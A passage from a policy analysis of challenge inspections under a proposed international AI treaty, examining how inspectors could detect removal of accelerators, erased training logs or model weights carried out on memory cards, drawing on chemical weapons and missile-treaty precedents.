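| Model weights | On a drive or over the network | Yes, by erasing them | Copies elsewhere |
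| Training logs (records of a run's settings and progress) | On a drive or over the network | Yes, by erasing them | Backups, staff laptops, electricity bills |
| Training data and code | On a drive or over the network | Yes, by erasing them | Copies elsewhere |

The logs may matter more than the weights. A common rule of thumb estimates the computation in a training run as follows, where a token is a word or part of a word:

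operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Suppose inspectors find a model with 70 billion weights. Training it on 2 trillion tokens would have taken about 8.4 × 10^23 operations, which is under the limit, while training it on 3 trillion would have taken about 1.26 × 10^24, which is over it. The file of weights looks much the same in both cases, so inspectors would need the logs or the data to work out which run produced it. At two bytes per weight, the model would take up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail.

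The evidence inspectors need also depends on the site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking that declared computing was used as claimed and checking that there is no undeclared computing. At a hidden data centre, the accelerators would be enough to prove a violation, and the host would need trucks to remove thousands of them. At a declared data centre, the accelerators are supposed to be there, so the case would rest on data, which the host could erase without moving anything off the site.

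### How the evidence differs from chemical evidence

Chemical residue can survive a clean-up, but an accelerator keeps no comparable trace of an old training run. Its working memory empties when the power goes off. Overwriting a drive can remove a file permanently, and destroying the key to an encrypted drive makes everything on it unreadable in moments.

The host would still have to find every copy of the evidence. A run that keeps thousands of accelerators busy for weeks leaves records in many systems, some of which belong to the electricity supplier or a contractor, and employees also remember the run. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways to verify an AI agreement, none of which depends on catching evidence at a gate. Three of them rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence.

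If a truck removes 50 shells from a chemical weapons site, the loss may show up in an inventory, but copying an AI model leaves nothing missing. Inspectors could even find the model's weights and prove the violation, yet fail to contain the model because a copy had left the day before. A perimeter around an AI facility would therefore have to stop a model from spreading as well as preserve evidence.

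*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests security strict enough that weights never leave a particular data centre. Developers may want this anyway to prevent theft, but other states would need to be able to verify it, and it would have to stop insiders as well as outsiders. It would also have to be in place long before a challenge inspection, because inspectors who arrive today can't tell whether somebody copied the weights last month.

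Inspectors watching the gates of an AI facility could not stop someone in another city from deleting its logs over the network. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to spread the training of a large model over several data centres with little loss of efficiency, so one site may hold only part of the evidence. Scher and colleagues foresee a company in one country employing someone in a second to operate chips in a third. The Convention's perimeter, a single continuous line on a map, could not enclose all of this. A requesting state would have to name the relevant storage systems and accounts as well as the building, and some of these might be in countries that nobody had accused.

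The same machines can also do both lawful and unlawful work. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, published by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, lists this as one of three places where comparisons with arms control fail. They write that sarin has no civilian use, but the same cluster of chips can train medical models and cyberweapons, so inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous.

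That contrast seems a little too sharp, because many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary industrial uses, and the Convention's definition already depends on purpose and quantity. A limit on computation would also require less judgement from inspectors, because they would be checking a number. But being able to use the same machines for banned and permitted work does make a clean-up much faster. A host could stop a banned run, start a permitted one on the same accelerators and show the inspectors a data centre running lawful work.

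The host might finish a banned training run after learning of an inspection, rather than stop it. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10^24 operations. At the same efficiency, 10,000 H100s would take about 28 hours. The Convention's five days of warning would be enough to complete such a run, copy the weights out and erase the logs, with more than three days to spare.

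### Adapting the Convention's rules

The rules for trucks would carry over best. Server racks are bulky, and an inspector who opens the back of a truck can recognise them. At a hidden data centre, guarding the vehicle exits would protect the main evidence, provided monitoring began soon enough.

Sampling in the 50-metre band would be nearly useless, because training a model puts nothing distinctive into the soil or the drains. The band would still give inspectors a place to watch from. The Convention exempts people and private cars from inspection as they leave, which would be much more damaging than at a chemical plant because one person could carry a whole model out.

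Self-monitoring would need the biggest change. The state should have to preserve evidence as well as record departures, starting at the moment of notice instead of a day later. Nobody could then lawfully delete logs, wipe drives or dismantle clusters. Inspectors could not confirm compliance from outside the fence, and a careful host might alter the records. Still, the host would find it hard to give an innocent explanation for a gap in the logs that began an hour after the notice.

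Preservation might also be easier to accept than search, since a host can keep a file without showing it to anyone.

### A draft treaty with a 24-hour deadline

Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on the Convention's, but made them much faster. Under Article X of their draft, a state must give access to a suspected site within 24 hours of the Executive Council calling for an inspection. In the meantime, other states may watch the site, and officials from a member state may inspect any people or vehicles leaving it. Scher and colleagues accept such intrusive rules because they start from the argument in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction.

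| | Convention, undeclared site | Scher and colleagues' draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start it | A member state | A member state, or the Council on the basis of its own information |
| Council's role | Three quarters must vote to stop it | Must approve it by consensus |
| Latest entry | 108 hours after the team arrives in the country | 24 hours after the Council's call |
| Who may be checked on leaving | Commercial and official vehicles | Any person or vehicle |
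| Who does the checking | International inspectors | Officials from a member state |
| Rules on deleting or sending data | None | None in Article X |

This would close two of the largest gaps in the Convention's exit rules, but only once officials reach the gates. Article X sets no deadline for their arrival, and if they needed 20 hours to fly in, they would guard the site for only four hours. The rule would work better if inspectors were already in the country. They probably would be, because the draft gives them continuing physical access to accelerators at declared facilities, and some could drive to the suspected site.

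The article is also very brief. It has no rules for drawing a perimeter and doesn't require the host to keep a record. Officials may "inspect" a person, but the text doesn't specify whether they may search pockets, open a laptop or keep a drive they find. Officials at the gate would face those questions within the first hour. The draft leaves details to annexes in several other places, and it probably needs a long annex on this subject.

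Other articles would help at declared sites. Each state must keep a register of its accelerator clusters, with serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. It must also give 14 days' notice of any planned transfer and may not destroy accelerators without supervision. Moving a truckload of chips without notice would therefore be a violation in itself, whereas under the Convention a truck's departure during an inspection may not be.

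The draft's most serious weakness is its requirement for consensus. The Executive Council's first members are the United States and China, and Article X does not exclude the accused state from the decision, so either could apparently block an inspection of its own data centres. Another version of the text requires only a majority, which would remove the veto in a larger council but not in a council of two. The draft compensates by letting both countries run their own verification and, as a last resort, by authorising sabotage or military strikes against AI facilities.

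The process may also be slower than the 24 hours suggest. Under Article XI, a state can first raise its concern with the suspect, which has five days to clarify, and then ask for an inspection if the answer is unsatisfactory. A guilty state would then have about as much warning as under the Convention. The accuser can avoid this by going straight to the Council, but a suspect that is a Council member will hear about the request there.

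Andersson Sundén and colleagues would start some inspections automatically. They note that states tend not to request challenge inspections when the suspected state has a powerful patron. Their proposed organisation would continuously monitor electricity grids, chip exports and cloud services, and an anomaly could trigger an inspection without any state making an accusation. Inspectors could then start watching the perimeter before a council had debated the case and leaked it. The drawback is false alarms, since an ordinary new customer could also cause a jump in power use. They leave calibrating the triggers to later work.

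The same centre's data suggest that states prefer a neutral body to investigate accusations. In Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues' *Who Watches?*, international bodies carried out 9 of the 13 challenge-type verifications in a set of 99 arms control mechanisms, although they ran only 21% of all the mechanisms. The numbers are small and don't show which inspections worked. Scher and colleagues instead give the exit checks to officials of individual states, but a search of Chinese engineers by American officials, or the reverse, could easily become a diplomatic incident.

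### How strong should the rights at the gate be?

The main argument for giving inspectors stronger rights is that the evidence is small and a host can quickly erase it or finish a banned run. Baker and colleagues add that states may refuse to limit their own AI work if they can't trust rivals to do the same. If evidence can leave the site unnoticed, an inspection that finds no violation gives rivals little reason for trust.

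The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles also allowed much tougher exit checks than the Convention does. About 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Inspectors could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, any vehicle large enough to carry a relevant missile. Both sides could tolerate this intrusion because it was reciprocal and because inspectors could ignore anything too small to hold a missile. A similar size limit would work for racks of accelerators but not for storage drives.

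One argument against stronger rights is that they could expose trade secrets. Weights and training methods are among an AI company's most valuable property, and an inspector who examines them could pass them to a competitor or a rival government. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the risks of their proposal. Harack and colleagues note that similar worries about the biotechnology industry helped keep a formal verification system out of the Biological Weapons Convention. The machines at a cloud data centre may also hold the records of hospitals, banks and thousands of other customers unconnected to the accusation. Freezing every drive could interrupt their services and conflict with laws that require companies to delete personal data.

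Sovereignty would be at least as difficult a problem. American negotiators objected to letting inspectors search every vehicle leaving a chemical site, so giving foreign officials the right to search employees would probably meet stronger resistance. Armed forces may use the same data centres, and a government might not want rivals to know which ones they use.

Some requests would also be abusive. A state could request an inspection to study a competitor's facilities, or time the request to disrupt the launch of a new model. Scher and colleagues cap challenge inspections at 20 a year in each state's territory, which still allows about one every 18 days. They also require both the inspected state and the requesting state to approve the inspectors. The Convention instead relies on its Council to deal with abusive requests.

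Even if governments accepted stronger inspection rights, the difficulty of hiring qualified inspectors would limit their use. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' pay at the OPCW and the IAEA at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The pay gap matters less at the gate, where a trained guard can recognise a server, than inside, where somebody has to spot a falsified training log. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also warn that AI changes on a cycle of 6 to 24 months, so inspection rules would need continual revision. Instructions for searching a truck would need few changes, but a list of permitted storage devices might be out of date before the first inspection.

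On balance, the arguments support much faster access than the Convention requires and some control over what people carry out, but they give less support to letting officials at the gate read what they find. If an employee is carrying a drive, both sides could seal it and leave it in a locker at the gate until they agree how to examine it. Until then, inspectors would learn nothing from the drive, and its owner couldn't take it away. This would address much of the concern about secrecy, but it would not protect a company from delay, or a customer whose only copy was on that drive. Governments could adopt a preservation order for the same reasons, with exceptions for hospitals and other services that have to keep running.

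## Can the removal of accelerators and servers be detected?

Inspectors would have a good chance of detecting the removal of thousands of accelerators, because the load would fill several trucks and leave large gaps in the building. They would be much less likely to detect the removal of a few dozen, which would fit in a car. In both cases, detection depends heavily on records made before the accusation, because inspectors who don't know how many machines a hall used to hold will struggle to show that some are missing.

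### The size of the hardware

One current rack is the GB300 NVL72, which NVIDIA designed and several companies sell. HPE's version holds 72 accelerators. It is 2.5 metres tall, takes up 0.6 by 1.07 metres of floor and weighs about 1.5 tonnes with its coolant. It normally draws about 132 kilowatts, roughly as much as 110 American homes use on average.

The rack holds 18 trays with four accelerators each. Lenovo, which sells the same design, lists each tray at 29 kg and 44 by 77 by 4.4 centimetres, so a tray would lie flat on the back seat of a car. Liquid carries away about 90% of the rack's heat. A pumping unit sends the liquid through hoses into pipes at the back of the rack, and quick-release couplings connect each tray to those pipes. Lenovo still expects customers to have a lift, two 30-litre coolant tanks and a spill kit ready when a technician comes.

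Some servers use fans instead of liquid cooling, so staff can remove them without draining coolant. One example is NVIDIA's DGX B300, which holds eight accelerators and has a listed weight of 168 kg.

The newest rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is in full production according to NVIDIA and also holds 72 accelerators. GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* gives the rack's size as 2.3 by 0.6 by 1.2 metres. Its trays have no internal cables or hoses, and NVIDIA advertises assembly and servicing 18 times faster than with the previous generation. Companies want fast servicing because idle machines cost them money, but it would also help a host trying to empty its racks in one night.

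### Ten thousand accelerators by truck

Suppose a host wants to remove 10,000 accelerators using trucks that each carry 20 tonnes, as in the earlier example of a chemical site. The table assumes that weight, rather than volume, limits each load and that the equipment is unboxed.

| What the host removes | Accelerators in each | Weight of each | Number needed | Total weight | Truckloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
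| Complete GB300 racks | 72 | 1,497 kg | 139 | 208 tonnes | 11 |
| DGX B300 servers | 8 | 168 kg | 1,250 | 210 tonnes | 11 |
| GB300 trays without the rack | 4 | 29 kg | 2,500 | 73 tonnes | 4 |

The number of trucks doesn't depend much on the exact rack. A related model from HPE weighs about 1.9 tonnes, which would raise the number from 11 to 14. Packaging matters more. If the host put the DGX servers back in their shipping boxes, a 13.6-metre trailer would hold about 66 of them, and the host would need 19 trucks.

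At one truck an hour, 11 trucks would leave in 11 hours, less than half of the 24-hour unmonitored period. Over the full 24 hours, trucks leaving at that rate could remove 312 racks, or about 22,000 accelerators, before anyone was required to record their number plates.

Disconnecting the racks would probably take longer than driving them away. Suppose a crew needs four hours to shut down a rack, drain it, disconnect it and roll it to the loading dock. Ten crews working around the clock would remove 60 racks in 24 hours. Those racks would hold 4,320 accelerators and fit in five trucks. To remove all 139 racks in that time, the host would need 24 crews. The four-hour figure is a guess, and a host that didn't care about damage could go faster, but a site with a normal maintenance staff would have trouble removing all its racks in a day. It would have to bring in more workers, any of whom could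 later talk to inspectors.

A car could carry ten trays, which together weigh 290 kg (about as much as four adults) and contain 40 accelerators. Moving 10,000 accelerators this way would take 250 trips, which guards and neighbours would surely notice. But a host may not need to hide that many. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty limits undeclared clusters to 16 H100s. By Lenovo's figures, an accelerator in a GB300 rack is about two and a half times as fast as an H100, so two trays, which hold eight accelerators, would exceed the limit.

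Two trays in a garage can't work as an AI cluster without a 50-volt supply, liquid cooling and a compatible rack. These requirements make it harder for the host to use the chips elsewhere, but they don't help if the trays were evidence, because the host can dispose of them.

### Checks that need a head start

Five checks could help, and they differ mainly in how much preparation they need.

| Check | What it can detect | What it misses | Must it be in place before the challenge? |
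|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of serial numbers | Declared machines that have disappeared | Machines nobody declared | Yes |
| Seals on racks | Somebody opening or moving a rack | What that person took | Yes, to cover the period before entry |
| Cameras facing the racks | When a machine left and who took it | Anything out of view | Yes |
| Weighing and X-raying vehicles at one open gate | Racks and other heavy loads | Small loads, and everything that left earlier | Scales can come with the team, but a large X-ray machine can't |
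| Count after entry | Large gaps between the machines, the building and the records | Small gaps, and where the machines went | No, though an inventory makes it far more useful |

Inspectors could compare the results of the other checks with an inventory. The register in Scher and colleagues' draft could serve as that inventory. For 10,000 accelerators in GB300 racks, it would have to cover 2,500 trays. At one tray a minute, a pair of inspectors would need 42 hours to read every label, half of the 84 hours the Convention allows for an inspection.

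Checking a sample of trays would be quicker. The inspectors should pick entries from the register and ask the host to produce those trays, since walking the aisles and reading labels would only show them trays that were still there. If 50 of the 2,500 trays were missing, a random sample of 100 entries would have about an 87% chance of including at least one missing tray.

The host might have an innocent explanation for a missing tray, since machines break and some go back to the manufacturer. Lenovo also recommends keeping spare trays on site, at least 2% of the number in use. For this facility, that would be 50 trays containing 200 accelerators, stored outside the racks. If the register left out spares and repairs, it would produce false alarms at honest sites, and a dishonest host could use them to explain a few dozen missing trays.

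Seals suit a warehouse better than a working data centre, where technicians have to open racks to replace failed parts. If 1% of the 2,500 trays needed repair each month, staff would break a seal almost every day, and somebody would have to witness the repair and apply a new seal. Tamper-proof server enclosures would give stronger protection, but Baker and colleagues list them among the things engineers still need to design and manufacture.

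Once inside, inspectors can use seals in a simpler way. They can seal each hall after counting its machines, so that the host can't move those machines to the next hall to be counted again. The Spanish trial team had a similar worry about munitions moving between stores. Sealing halls this way needs no preparation and lasts only a few days, so most repairs could wait.

Cameras pointed at the racks are the most valuable of the checks that need preparation, because they would also cover the unmonitored period. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras, mainly to show that declared chips stay in place. Racks don't move in normal operation, so software could flag the few minutes of footage in which something changed.

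Pictures of rack doors reveal very little about the model running inside, so hosts would probably accept cameras more readily than access to logs. But the cameras would not show whether a tray still contained its original chips, and a host could switch them off. A camera failure just after notice of an inspection would be suspicious, though it wouldn't prove what equipment had left the site.

All three checks work only at facilities the inspectors already know about. A hidden data centre would have no register to sample from, no seals and no cameras, so the team would have to rely on checks at the gate and on what it found inside.

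### How inspectors watched the gates of missile plants

The best-known precedent is the monitoring of the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk and a former rocket motor plant at Magna, Utah, under the 1987 INF treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

Votkinsk had made the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and it still made the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* explains that the two missiles were hard to tell apart because they had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters on similar railcars. One useful difference was the length of the second stage, 2.87 metres on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25, so the inspectors had to find a 20-centimetre difference inside a closed canister.

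The resident inspectors could patrol the perimeter but could not enter the plant. At Votkinsk they could use an X-ray system called CargoScan to see the missile inside a railcar. Eight times a year they could also choose a canister to be opened. The Soviet Union could not know in advance which canister they would choose, so hiding even one SS-20 risked discovery.

At Magna, the treaty's size limits kept the inspectors' work manageable, because most of what leaves a factory is smaller than those limits. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Soviet inspectors checked vehicles carrying a missile stage, or cargo that the Americans had declared to be more than 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres in diameter.

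The X-ray system, CargoScan, took a long time to arrive. Monitoring began in July 1988, but in June 1989 Soviet engineers were still finishing the buildings for it, and the Americans had yet to ship and test the equipment. In March 1990, 20 months after the first inspectors moved in, a missile left Votkinsk while the two sides were arguing over whether the machine was ready. Lifflander (2015) calls the episode a rare low point in carrying out the treaty. An OPCW team, by contrast, has at most a few days to set up at a gate.

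The START treaty on long-range missiles continued the idea. According to DTRA, the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, American monitoring under START began in January 1995 at Votkinsk and at Pavlograd in Ukraine. The Pavlograd operation closed that May by agreement with Ukraine, leaving the plant open only to suspect-site inspections. The US State Department's *Annex 5 to the Inspection Protocol* sets out how the checks worked:

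1. At ordinary road exits, inspectors measured vehicles. Any vehicle too small to hold a missile could leave without further inspection.
2. Larger vehicles went to a single portal. The host had to announce them at least 30 minutes ahead and say whether they contained a missile.
3. If the host said there was no missile, it had to demonstrate this to the inspectors' satisfaction. The host chose whether they would start by measuring the vehicle, weighing it or looking inside.
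4. A vehicle that proved too small or too light could go. Otherwise, the inspectors looked inside.
5. If they found a closed container, they could measure it, see it opened, see it unloaded or X-ray it, again at the host's choice.

This procedure protected secrets better than a general right to search, because the host could pick the least revealing method that answered the question. It was also stricter than the Chemical Weapons Convention on the most important point, which is when a vehicle may leave. The vehicle had to stay until the inspectors had finished and were satisfied, whereas an OPCW team can't hold a truck whose driver refuses to open it.

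### A portal for racks

The same arrangement could work at a data centre with one open gate for trucks, and most of the equipment is cheap. The portal equipment in the US State Department's *Annex 9 to the Inspection Protocol* includes traffic lights, floodlights, measuring rods, tape measures, sensors that show whether a gate is open, and infrared and magnetic sensors. The host supplied the weight sensors. A challenge inspection team could bring or borrow most of this.

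An X-ray machine for whole trucks could be hard to provide at short notice. START assumed that imaging equipment would be permanently installed. If none was in place and the host wanted a container X-rayed, it had to give six months' notice of the shipment. Inspectors looking for racks may not need X-rays, because a rack is 2.3 to 2.5 metres tall and hard to mistake for anything else. Opening the truck's doors should settle most cases in a minute. X-rays would be more useful for sealed crates that the host had a good reason not to open.

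Scales can rule out the removal of heavy equipment. A van that weighs only 300 kg more than it does empty can't contain a 1.5-tonne rack, and inspectors could let it through. But the van could contain ten trays. A single tray weighs less than half as much as the driver, so weighing vehicles at a gate wouldn't reveal it.

The size limit has the same problem. Almost no private car could carry a complete rack, so a rack-sized limit would spare commuters from searches, as START did. A tray-sized limit would cover nearly every car, and inspectors would again have to search 60 vehicles at the end of a shift, which the Convention doesn't allow. Governments would have to decide how many accelerators matter to them. A rack-sized limit loses little if the concern is a cluster of thousands, but if it's the 16 H100s in Scher and colleagues' draft, inspectors can't enforce the limit at the gate without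 searching cars.

Data centres are easier to monitor than missile plants in one respect. Votkinsk routinely shipped large objects, and inspectors had to tell the permitted ones from the banned ones. A data centre delivers its product over a cable, so trucks mostly arrive full and leave empty, apart from packaging, waste and broken machines. A heavy truck going out should therefore be unusual enough to justify a close look. This would be less true during an upgrade, when a site may replace thousands of older accelerators within weeks.

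Staffing limits how many sites could have permanent portal monitoring like that at the missile plants. Teams of 30 at 100 data centres would require 3,000 resident inspectors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that sites with 5,000 chips or fewer may need monitoring too, because several of them could carry out a large training run together. Permanent portals therefore make sense only at a few very large sites. Elsewhere, monitoring would have to rely mostly on cameras and occasional visits.

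### Counting what is left

Once inside, inspectors can compare the machines with the building around them. If the host had removed 139 racks, there would be 139 empty places on the floor, each with unconnected coolant hoses and heavy power cables. HPE allows at most eight racks to share one cooling unit, so at least 18 cooling units would also be idle. Each tray has four high-speed network ports, one per accelerator, so around 10,000 network connections would no longer lead to a machine.

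All this would be hard to tidy up in a day, but it would not prove that the racks had ever arrived. Companies often build halls before the hardware is delivered, so a hall may be half-empty only because some of its racks have not been delivered yet.

Power capacity gives only a rough idea of how many accelerators a building can hold. HPE recommends wiring for 192 kilowatts per GB300 rack to cover peaks, although the rack normally draws 132. A hall wired this way for 139 racks would have a supply of about 26.7 megawatts. Inspectors who knew only the size of the supply could reasonably expect anything from 139 to 202 racks, or from 10,000 to about 14,500 accelerators. If they counted 10,000, they couldn't tell whether the hall was full or the operator had just removed about 4,500.

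For the newer Vera Rubin racks, NVIDIA suggests 40,000 accelerators for a site of 100 megawatts, or 2.5 kilowatts each. An inspector could use this as a starting point for a site with only these racks. Many sites have several generations of hardware, and there the inspector would also need to know the mix.

Actual electricity consumption is better evidence than capacity. The 139 racks would draw about 18 megawatts in normal use, so the electricity supplier's meter would show a sharp fall on the night they were removed. The operator may not control the supplier, though the government might. A drop in power could also mean that the operator had switched the machines off, so the inspectors would need to find the idle machines before accepting that explanation. Baker and colleagues suggest using trusted power meters to estimate how much computing a data centre has done.

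The site's own management system may hold a more precise record. NVIDIA (2025) describes a separate network in its older GB200 racks that connects to the controllers in every tray, switch and power shelf. If the operator kept logs from this network, they would probably show when each tray stopped responding. Because the host controls the logs, a complete set would be more useful for supporting an honest host's account than for exposing a dishonest one. But if the logs showed 2,500 trays and the inspectors found 1,800, the host would have to explain the missing 700.

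### What a smuggling case says about paperwork

Finally, inspectors can compare the count with purchase records. These are useful because the seller also has a copy, which the host can't easily alter if the seller is in another country. But the records only show who claimed to buy the accelerators, and someone else may have them.

False shipping papers can disguise accelerators as other goods. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they and others exported or tried to export NVIDIA H100 and H200 accelerators worth at least $160 million, using papers that misdescribed the goods and hid their destination. At about $30,000 each, that would be more than 5,000 accelerators.

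In related charges, prosecutors alleged that buyers had claimed the accelerators were for customers in the United States or in countries that could legally receive them. Workers at American warehouses then allegedly replaced NVIDIA's labels with labels for a made-up brand.

All of this hardware had serial numbers, but they didn't stop the shipments. A serial number helps only if somebody later visits the buyer to look for the machine, and in ordinary sales nobody had that job. For the same reason, inspectors shouldn't rely on the label on a box or a tray. They could also read the identifiers that accelerators store electronically and compare them with the manufacturer's list, but this takes longer and requires the host to switch the machine on.

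The records did help investigators eventually unravel the scheme, and the authorities seized more than $50 million in NVIDIA hardware and cash. But the investigators had months to work, as well as powers to search premises and obtain bank records inside their own country. International inspectors would have three and a half days and whatever documents the host chose to show them. They would do better if the treaty body had collected sales records from manufacturers before the inspection, so that they could compare the host's papers with those records.

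The case also matters for hidden data centres, because more than 5,000 accelerators is enough for a serious training run, and a buyer who acquired them this way would have no reason to register them. The whole inspection scheme in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore depends on preventing smuggling. The paper also favours tracking chips through their supply chain over searching for secret data centres, partly because only a few companies make the chips.

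### What could be ready soon

The same report concludes that physical inspections to locate chips could begin immediately if governments granted access. People already know how to count machines, install cameras and watch a gate, so the main obstacle is political. Finding out what the machines have been computing is harder. Harack and colleagues point out that hardware is easier to control than data or algorithms because it is physical.

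Newly made accelerators could eventually report their location, which would reduce the need for people at the gate. The chip would answer messages from servers in known places, and the delay would show the maximum distance between the chip and each server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes two milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 kilometres from the server.

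Location reports from chips could reveal that a rack had crossed an ocean, but not that it had moved to a warehouse across town. A chip without power can't respond, so inspectors would have to find out whether it was broken, in storage or gone. Each chip would also need a secret key to prove its identity, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes protecting that key as the main security problem, and predicts that chips will need better tamper resistance before states can rely on the reports.

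## Can storage media carried by people be detected?

A search at the gate has a fair chance of finding a box of data-centre drives, but inspectors can't rely on it to find a memory card. The Convention exempts people from inspection as they leave. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would let officials inspect them, but that would do little to help them find a card the size of a fingernail. Controls inside the building are more promising because they can make it harder to copy the data onto a card.

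### A trillion weights on one card

The size of a model file depends on how many weights the model has and how precisely the file stores them:

size in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

A trillion weights take up about 1 terabyte at 8 bits (one byte) each. Anyone can now download models of this size. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reported one such release in October. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* has 2.8 trillion weights, which would take up 1.4 terabytes in its 4-bit format. The actual download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), probably because some parts of the model need more than 4 bits per weight.

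Either model would fit on one of the 2-terabyte microSD cards that Sandisk (2026) and Lexar (2026) list among their products. A microSD card measures 15 by 11 by 1 millimetres, according to the software company MiniTool. SanDisk announced a 4-terabyte microSD card in 2024. It is late, but samples were almost ready by the Computex trade fair in 2026, according to Digital Camera World's *World's first 8TB SD and 4TB microSD cards are coming soon!* (2026).

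Data-centre drives can hold more than 100 terabytes in a case not much bigger than a pack of cards. They are much easier to find than a microSD card because they are bulkier and contain far more metal.

Other evidence varies in size. Text takes roughly four bytes per token, so the 3 trillion tokens in the earlier example of a banned training run would fill about 12 terabytes, or six cards. The run's logs could be far smaller than the model. If a large site stored ten petabytes in total, copying it all would fill 5,000 of these cards, so a host that wanted to remove everything would have to take the drives themselves.

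Copying also takes time. Digital Camera World's *Lexar reveals the fastest 2TB microSD card ever made* gives a top write speed of 180 megabytes per second for Lexar's card. At that speed, copying 1 terabyte takes just over an hour and a half, and copying Kimi K3 takes about 2 hours 25 minutes. A monitoring system inside the facility would therefore have at least 90 minutes to detect the copying, compared with the 20 seconds a guard at the gate might have to notice the card.

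### Removal, copying and destruction

Inspectors have three different things to worry about, and searching people helps with only two of them.

| What the host does | What inspectors may notice afterwards | Does searching people help? | More useful control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries out the only copy of some evidence | An empty drive slot or a gap in the records | Yes, especially if the evidence is on full-sized drives | Inventory and seals on drives |
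| Carries out an extra copy | Perhaps a record of the copying, but nothing is missing | Yes, but it will often fail | Control of ports and of who can read the data |
| Destroys a drive on site | A missing or damaged drive | No | Supervised destruction, or none during the inspection |

If someone carries out the only copy of a training log, the inspectors could be unable to prove their case. Carrying out an extra copy of the weights doesn't weaken the case, but if the agreement is meant to stop dangerous models from spreading, missing a single memory card with the weights on it could defeat the agreement's purpose.

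### Searching people as they leave

High-security sites combine several screening methods. A walk-through metal detector creates a magnetic field and sounds an alarm when metal disturbs it. A body scanner typically uses weak radio waves to show objects under clothing, and an X-ray machine shows what is in a bag. None of these machines can read data, so a guard who finds a memory card still doesn't know whether it holds an AI model's weights.

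That is a good reason to ban all personal devices from the data halls, so that guards don't have to decide which phones or cards are harmless. *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone*, an essay proposing secure reading rooms for people who audit AI models, notes that such rooms typically require visitors to hand over their phones and belongings on entry.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues at the RAND Corporation (2026), sets out five levels of protection for the techniques behind AI models. Random spot checks of staff start at level 3. At level 4, staff must leave personal devices outside certain work areas, and guards screen staff on the way out, which can include searching bags and clothing or using walk-through detectors. The report does not say which level a company should choose, but warns that levels 4 and 5 would probably change how organisations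 work.

Most AI companies may still fall short. In an undated talk, *Security*, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3 on a related scale for protecting model weights.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the most demanding current proposal, describes how to protect AI models against the most capable state attackers. The draft puts anything that can reach the protected models inside "Red Zones", which have no wireless devices. People enter and leave through mantraps, small spaces between two interlocking doors that admit one person at a time. A mantrap reliably records who left and when, but not what they were carrying.

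The draft contains no rule of its own on searching people as they leave. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as building construction, and organisations are meant to draw many others from existing high-security standards. American government guidance on AI data centres doesn't yet cover exit searches either. In July, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft of its own, Guo and Tomlinson's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026). That document leaves the site perimeter and personnel to a related initiative, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

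### Two hundred people through one lane

If 200 people finish a shift together and leave through a single lane, and each takes 20 seconds, the last person gets out after 67 minutes. The average wait is about 33 minutes, or roughly 110 hours in total for each shift change. Almost half of them would wait longer than the 35 minutes that an American court accepted in the case mentioned earlier.

Alarms add to the delay. A microSD card contains so little metal that a detector sensitive enough to find one would also respond to many ordinary items, such as zips and jewellery. The table shows how this trade-off might look if one person in the queue has a card and each follow-up search takes five minutes. The detection and false-alarm rates are illustrative assumptions.

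| Detector setting | Chance that the card causes an alarm | False-alarm rate | People searched | Work for one search team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 2% | About 4 | 20 minutes |
| Medium | 30% | 10% | About 20 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| High | 60% | 40% | About 80 | 6 hours 40 minutes |

At the medium setting, someone who sets off the alarm has only about a 1.5% chance of being the person with the card. Guards who search dozens of innocent colleagues every day will probably become less careful. Even if a follow-up search finds the card nine times out of ten, the overall chance of catching it is 27%.

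The host could improve these figures by having staff change into work clothes without metal fasteners, which would allow a more sensitive setting with fewer false alarms. Screening people at the door of the data hall would also help, because most employees never need to go in. If only 20 of the 200 do, they can pass through the lane in under seven minutes, and guards have time to search them properly.

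RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built sites with restricted physical access, which it says developers could build now with proven technology. It recommends them for uses such as national security and emergency response, because the restrictions make them unsuitable for general use. An ordinary commercial data centre would have more people to screen.

Screening works better when the host has to make many trips. With a 27% chance of detection on each trip, inspectors would have about a 96% chance of catching at least one in ten. Removing a hall's drives could take that many trips, but the host can carry out a model or a set of logs in one.

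### Controls on ports and drives

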